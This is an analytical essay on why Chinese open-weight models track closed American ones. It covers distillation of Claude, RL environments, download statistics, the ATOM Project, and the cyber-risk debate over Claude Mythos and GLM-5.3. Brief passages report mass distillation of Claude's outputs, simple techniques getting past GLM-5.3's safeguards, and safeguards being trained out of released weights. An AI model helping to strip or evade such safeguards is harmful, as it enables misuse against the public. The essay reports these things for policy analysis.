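American companies put much more weight on distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic called distillation a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objected to competitors using Claude's answers to gain abilities in a fraction of the time and cost. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI and Google had also reported such use by Chinese companies, and that all three American companies considered it a breach of contract.

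Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) went further, saying distillation had been used "extensively to help overseas AI laboratories keep pace". The company said early evidence suggested that its new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports the best experimental evidence. In that test, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full written reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

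So the form of the data matters a good deal, at least in coding. The test is weaker evidence about the lag, because judging that would require the score of the same model trained without any Claude data.

Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety problem because companies release distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, likewise treats distillation as a matter of safety and national security. Those concerns could be justified even if distillation explained only a small part of how open models keep up.

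Lambert accepts that distillation helps, but he wrote on Interconnects that it was no panacea and that changes to it, for instance through regulation, would not decide the balance between open and closed models. In July, Lambert (2026) went further in *6 months to live for open models*, calling the campaign against distillation largely "regulatory capture" and saying Anthropic had shared minimal technical evidence. He pointed out that Anthropic would gain commercially from a ban on its Chinese rivals, though as an open-model advocate he has an interest on the other side.

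Ai2's experience gives his view some support. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he wrote that the Olmo models were trained on outputs from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were trained largely on outputs from Chinese open-weight ones. Ai2 trained on a stronger model's answers and still fell behind. For some purposes, the closed model wasn't necessary. When the Tülu team used Llama 3.1 405B instead of GPT-4o to grade answers, the average score fell only from 57.3 to 57.2.

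But Ai2 worked on a smaller scale. The exchanges Anthropic counted outnumber Tülu 3's supervised examples by about 17 to one, so Chinese companies may have got much more out of the method. Distillation at scale also takes a lot of computing power, so a developer short of chips cannot reach the front by copying alone. Anthropic's report makes the point about computing power, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* uses it to argue for export controls on chips. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models.

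Anthropic's defences may show whether distillation keeps Chinese models close. Provided the defences work as well as the company says and other developers follow, the models' lag should grow during 2027 if it does, and barely change if Lambert is right. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, which is too soon to show the defences' effect.

### Practice tasks and real users

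Lambert argues that people who focus on distillation overlook reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the sets of automatically checked tasks that models now train on. He says a few leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. That would explain why the lag between closed and open-weight models has stayed roughly constant, since the followers train on similar tasks some months later and catch up on the skills those tasks teach.

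His explanation fits the record but is hard to check because these sales are private. He had reason to know the market. Two months after making the argument, he began advising the data supplier Mercor.

The discount probably does little for fully open models. Ai2 or Marin would have to publish any environment it trained on, and a company that hopes to resell that environment has little reason to allow this. Lambert lists public RL environments among the most neglected research questions in post-training. If environments matter as much as he thinks, this obstacle is the most convincing reason for fully open models to fall behind Qwen and Kimi while the gap between those two and Claude stays the same.

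Data from real users may matter as well, though ordinary chat data had a modest effect in Tülu 3. The model's supervised training included 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When the team left them out, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a chat test fell from 12.4 to 7.5 percent, and its overall average fell by just over a point.

Lambert expects much more from feedback from users of coding agents. He called this the first clear technical area where closed companies could dominate, but wrote only that they were "potentially" training on it directly. The lag has held steady through 2026, with no sign of a large advantage yet. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi and can learn from its own customers, while Ai2 has no comparable business.

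### Money

Money underlies most of these explanations because it buys chips, staff and practice tasks. Lambert expects the contest to depend mainly on who can keep paying, which is why he forecast in April that Chinese open-weight companies would run into funding trouble first.

His own writing gives some reasons for doubt. In the same list of predictions, he argued that training a strong model just behind the leaders costs little compared with running one for large numbers of users. If so, a company could lose much of its revenue and still afford to train, or a government could pay instead. In July he described Zhipu's share price as "rocketing", which suggests the company was not about to run out of money.

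Fully open developers have a less certain income because they give away everything a customer might pay for and depend on grants and donated computing. Losing a single donor can set a project back a year. Marin's largest run relied on Jensen Huang's foundation, and Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called Huang's resignation from Nvidia a major setback for American open models.

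## Who uses which open models, and the call for American ones

By mid-2025, researchers and companies were increasingly building on Chinese models, and Lambert's worry about this led him to campaign for American open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measures the shift by tracking about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026.

### Downloads, derivatives and use

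Most of their data come from Hugging Face, where they counted downloads and derivatives (models made by adapting another model's released weights). For evidence of actual use, they turned to OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many companies' models and gave them monthly token counts for its ten busiest open models.

Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. American downloads had quadrupled in a year, but Chinese downloads had grown almost twelvefold.

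China's share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, with Qwen alone accounting for 69 percent. But Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that month, and Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40 percent or more. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8 to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model for each automated software test adds a download per test. A company that copies a large model to its own servers may add only one download, however many customers it serves. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads, and this way of counting probably inflates their share.

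Lambert and Brand answer that all the usage data they could find show the same trends. The data do agree on how China compares with the United States, but much less on individual companies. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2 percent of OpenRouter's open-model tokens by January, with no matching rise in downloads.

Much of the use is also out of public view. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) called every available measure "incredibly imprecise". He reported that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customers had adapted for themselves. Fireworks said this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer.

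### Adoption adjusted for size

Small models get far more downloads than large ones, so raw totals say little about whether a large model has done well. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size at the same age:

$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

RAM stands for Relative Adoption Metric. *D* is the number of downloads model *m* has had *t* days after release, and *C*₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in *m*'s size class, *b*, had at the same age. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had about 166,000 downloads after a week and the tenth-ranked model in its class had about 24,000, so its score was roughly 7.

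| Model | Country | Size class (parameters) | Score at 7 days | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B | US | 100–250 billion | 19.2 | 20.3 at 180 days |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | US | 100–250 billion | 17.0 | 11.0 at 60 days |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | China | 1–5 billion | 7.0 | 4.1 at 60 days |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 | China | Over 250 billion | 5.9 | 7.4 at 90 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 4.2 | 0.8 at 90 days |
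| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | China | Over 250 billion | 1.6 | 9.6 at 90 days |

The two American models do very well, partly because they have few competitors of their size. By May 2026 gpt-oss 120B had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 6.1 million for the runner-up, an older model from the French company Mistral. The scores can also be a poor guide to individual models. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand monitored, yet by May it had the fourth-highest download total in its class. Still, the results for gpt-oss and Nemotron suggest that American developers can find users quickly when they release a good model of a convenient size.

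### Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and the decline of Llama

Qwen leads because Alibaba releases many models, including small ones that are cheap to run and adapt. Six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

DeepSeek became popular through a few very large models. It has 47 percent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, the only size range in which Qwen has no clear lead. V3 and R1 together accounted for up to 75.6 percent of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in June 2025. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1 percent, as users moved to newer Chinese models.

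Moonshot's Kimi models score near the top of the open field, so they determine the measured lag behind closed models, but most people build on other open models. Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by May 2026, less than half as many as DeepSeek's R1. Size is one obstacle to wider use. Lambert said in October that a model as large and slow as Kimi K3.1 Pro has to be good at vague, exploratory work, because a smaller DeepSeek model can do well-defined coding tasks much faster.

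Meta's Llama was the standard choice through most of 2023 and 2024. Its share of new derivatives peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, a month before Alibaba released Qwen 2.5. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen 3, and disappointed. By August no Llama model was among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, though Meta had held 37.4 percent of the tokens in January. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September.

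Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the founding text of the ATOM Project, argues that Meta's isolation mattered more than any single bad model. Meta was the only American company regularly releasing its best models openly, and it was competing with five strong Chinese laboratories. Llama's licence also led some businesses to ask lawyers whether their use complied, while Chinese developers adopted simpler terms.

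People have kept using older Llama models. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most-downloaded model of its size, with 152.4 million downloads. This tendency to stay with familiar models protected Meta for a while, but it will now slow any American recovery in open models because businesses and researchers have built so much on Qwen.

### The ATOM Project's case

Lambert first made his proposal in July 2025, in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*. He wanted a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1 within two years, and estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. He asked only that it match the abilities of 2025's leading models, not that it be the best model of 2027.

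A month later he expanded this into the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. Its first premise is that AI research depends on open models. Academics test new ideas on models they can download and modify, so the countries that make those models influence what researchers study and which tools they use. Lambert's example is RLVR, which researchers had mostly studied on Qwen because Qwen was strong in mathematics and code.

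The second premise is that depending on Chinese models is risky. Lambert wrote that nobody could ever prove that a Chinese model would not leave security holes in the code it writes, though he thought such holes very unlikely in the near future. He also doubted that American companies could fix such problems by retraining Chinese models.

The first premise is well supported, but it doesn't show that research suffers when the models are Chinese. An American student can download Qwen as easily as a Chinese student. Research is at greater risk if the supply of Chinese models stops, which could happen if Chinese laboratories run into the funding trouble Lambert forecast. American researchers would then have few good new models to work on.

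The August text recommended at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading chips. It later recommended several clusters of that size and several centres, so that laboratories could learn from one another and the failure of one would matter less. It called for results within six to twelve months.

This was a bigger request than July's. Lambert later estimated in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that about 100 Nvidia H100 chips cost roughly $10,000 a day. At that price, 10,000 chips cost about $365 million a year, or $730 million over two years, which is more than his July estimate. A long contract would lower the price, but several clusters would still cost well over a billion dollars.

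Lambert may still get the model he asked for in July. Marin's largest model is about four fifths the size of DeepSeek V3, and the team planned to finish pre-training it seven months before his deadline. Whether it is as capable as he wanted depends on post-training, which has been Marin's weak point so far.

### Talent, licences and the new American models

The August text said America had "the talent, compute, and capital" to lead in open models and only needed to direct those resources. Dylan Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, disagrees. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) quotes him saying "It's not money, it's talent, man" to explain why nobody had spent a few billion dollars to beat Kimi.

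Patel argues that most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while the rest are scattered across a hundred start-ups. He considers Moonshot's staff about as skilled as those at the leading American laboratories and better than the team at Thinking Machines, an American start-up that releases open models. He adds that DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have all outspent Chinese laboratories but sometimes fallen behind them.

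Lambert wrote that he agreed completely. This is a large concession because, if Patel is right, another 10,000 chips would help only a team that already had the right people, and advocates would have to campaign for recruitment as well as funding.

Amazon's Ergo is some evidence against Patel's view. Amazon had shut its artificial general intelligence lab in July 2026 and laid off staff, so Lambert and Brand expected nothing from it. Just over two weeks after Lambert endorsed Patel's view, Amazon released Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters. It was the first American open-weight model in some time to come about as close to the leading closed models as Chinese ones do, though it still scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon also had experience from its Nova models, so a newcomer with the same money might not do as well.

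Other American developers had become more active. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the same month as the ATOM text. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small in November 2026. Lambert called it the best Western open-weight model in a while, though far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. He thought Nvidia's Nemotron had good people and the right ambition but had not yet delivered.

Not all of these models are free to use. Brand recalled that after DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, other developers switched to open licences. By late 2026 more of them were choosing licences that require larger commercial users to share revenue, which he called "two steps backwards". Amazon's Ergo has such a licence and an acceptable-use policy, while Nvidia and Thinking Machines use much more open terms. Brand doubted that the income would matter enough to a company of Amazon's size to justify the legal work the licence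 creates for customers. If complicated terms helped to drive users from Llama to Qwen, Amazon risks losing users in the same way.

Ergo also gives researchers less than the ATOM Project asked for, because it is open-weight rather than fully open. It addresses dependence on China but does little to help them study how training works.

American open models lost their most powerful supporter when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Lambert expected much of the funding to disappear. He also valued Huang's political influence, and wrote that the field now had nobody to "pick up the phone" in a crisis. Nvidia had not dropped its open-model programme, however. It still profits when many companies build models, and on 1 December it announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027.

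In April 2026, Lambert forecast that the United States would slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027. He cited Nemotron, Arcee AI's models and Google's Gemma 4, which he called "a wild success". Ergo makes the forecast more plausible. But the newer American developers, including Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM but not OpenAI, had about 56 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone. If the American share of new derivatives starts to rise, that would fit Lambert's forecast, even if China's lead in total downloads keeps growing.

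### The safety objection: from Claude Mythos to GLM-5.3

A short lag is good news for people who want to use open models but bad news for those who worry about misuse. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, block accounts and change safeguards. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker cannot take it back, and users can train the safeguards out.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "fail to work in open models", because they depend on bad actors not having the weights. If open models trail closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, defences that work for closed models protect people for about that long.

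On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Two days later, Lambert replied on Interconnects that people had raised similar alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4. He called the 6 to 18 months that open developers take to reproduce a closed laboratory's abilities "a total blessing". He added that few attackers could afford to run such a large model.

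But he took this case more seriously than the earlier ones. He accepted that hacking might be a red line beyond which releasing weights became morally grey. He also asked whether open models were keeping pace at hacking or only at ordinary coding.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August and had released its weights by early September, about five months after the Mythos announcement. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued that models like Mythos "have now arrived" with open weights. They found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude.

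Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others support part of it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reached the same view, though it found that the model still trailed the leaders. Tom Uren therefore went too far when he wrote in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that open models had closed the gap, though the gap was short enough to matter.

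In early October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and little had visibly changed. He added that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Weeks later, researchers disclosed a wave of serious software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) said he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and that "fine" might not be the right word. He suspected that closed models had found most of the flaws, but said he was very unsure and not a security expert.

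The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release don't support Lambert's claim about April. By September, defenders had had Mythos for five months, and Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before that work began. If the autumn passed without a disaster, the lag may be part of the reason, which would support what Lambert wrote in April more than what he wrote in October.

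Open models can help defenders too. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter DeepLearning.AI published in July, describes an attack in which closed models' safeguards stopped them from helping the defenders, who turned to an open model instead. Both make a good case for giving defenders access, but neither shows that defenders will always repair their systems before attackers reach them.

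### Proposals to restrict open models

By June 2026, the US government had ordered reviews of new AI models and barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced ones. Lambert and Xu (2026) feared in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that open models would be restricted next. In July, Lambert reported White House discussions of an executive order. He thought the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open models clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, probably within six months.

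His main argument against banning open models is that an American ban would not stop anyone else. Another country could train and release a similar model, and criminals would still download it, while law-abiding American companies and defenders would lose access. He concedes that a global agreement could limit open models, but he does not expect one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, argues against the opposite policy of exempting open models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he says that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish "any model they like, provided it is 'open'". The two arguments are compatible, because a national law that exempts open models leaves a large gap, and one that covers them still cannot bind developers in China.

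A developer can also delay its own release, as Zhipu did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time, citing safety. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. A delay gives defenders extra time without permanently denying anyone the model, but it depends on each developer's willingness to wait.

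The ban Lambert feared had not come by early December, with about a month left in the six-month period he had given. He still thought that a single attack using a Chinese open-weight model could lead the government to cut off access to such models. To avoid a ban, he had proposed in July that an American company release a comparable open model, so that politicians would stop treating open models as a Chinese problem. Uren came round to a similar demand in November, in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026). Such a model would protect American users from a sudden loss of supply, but attackers could download it too.
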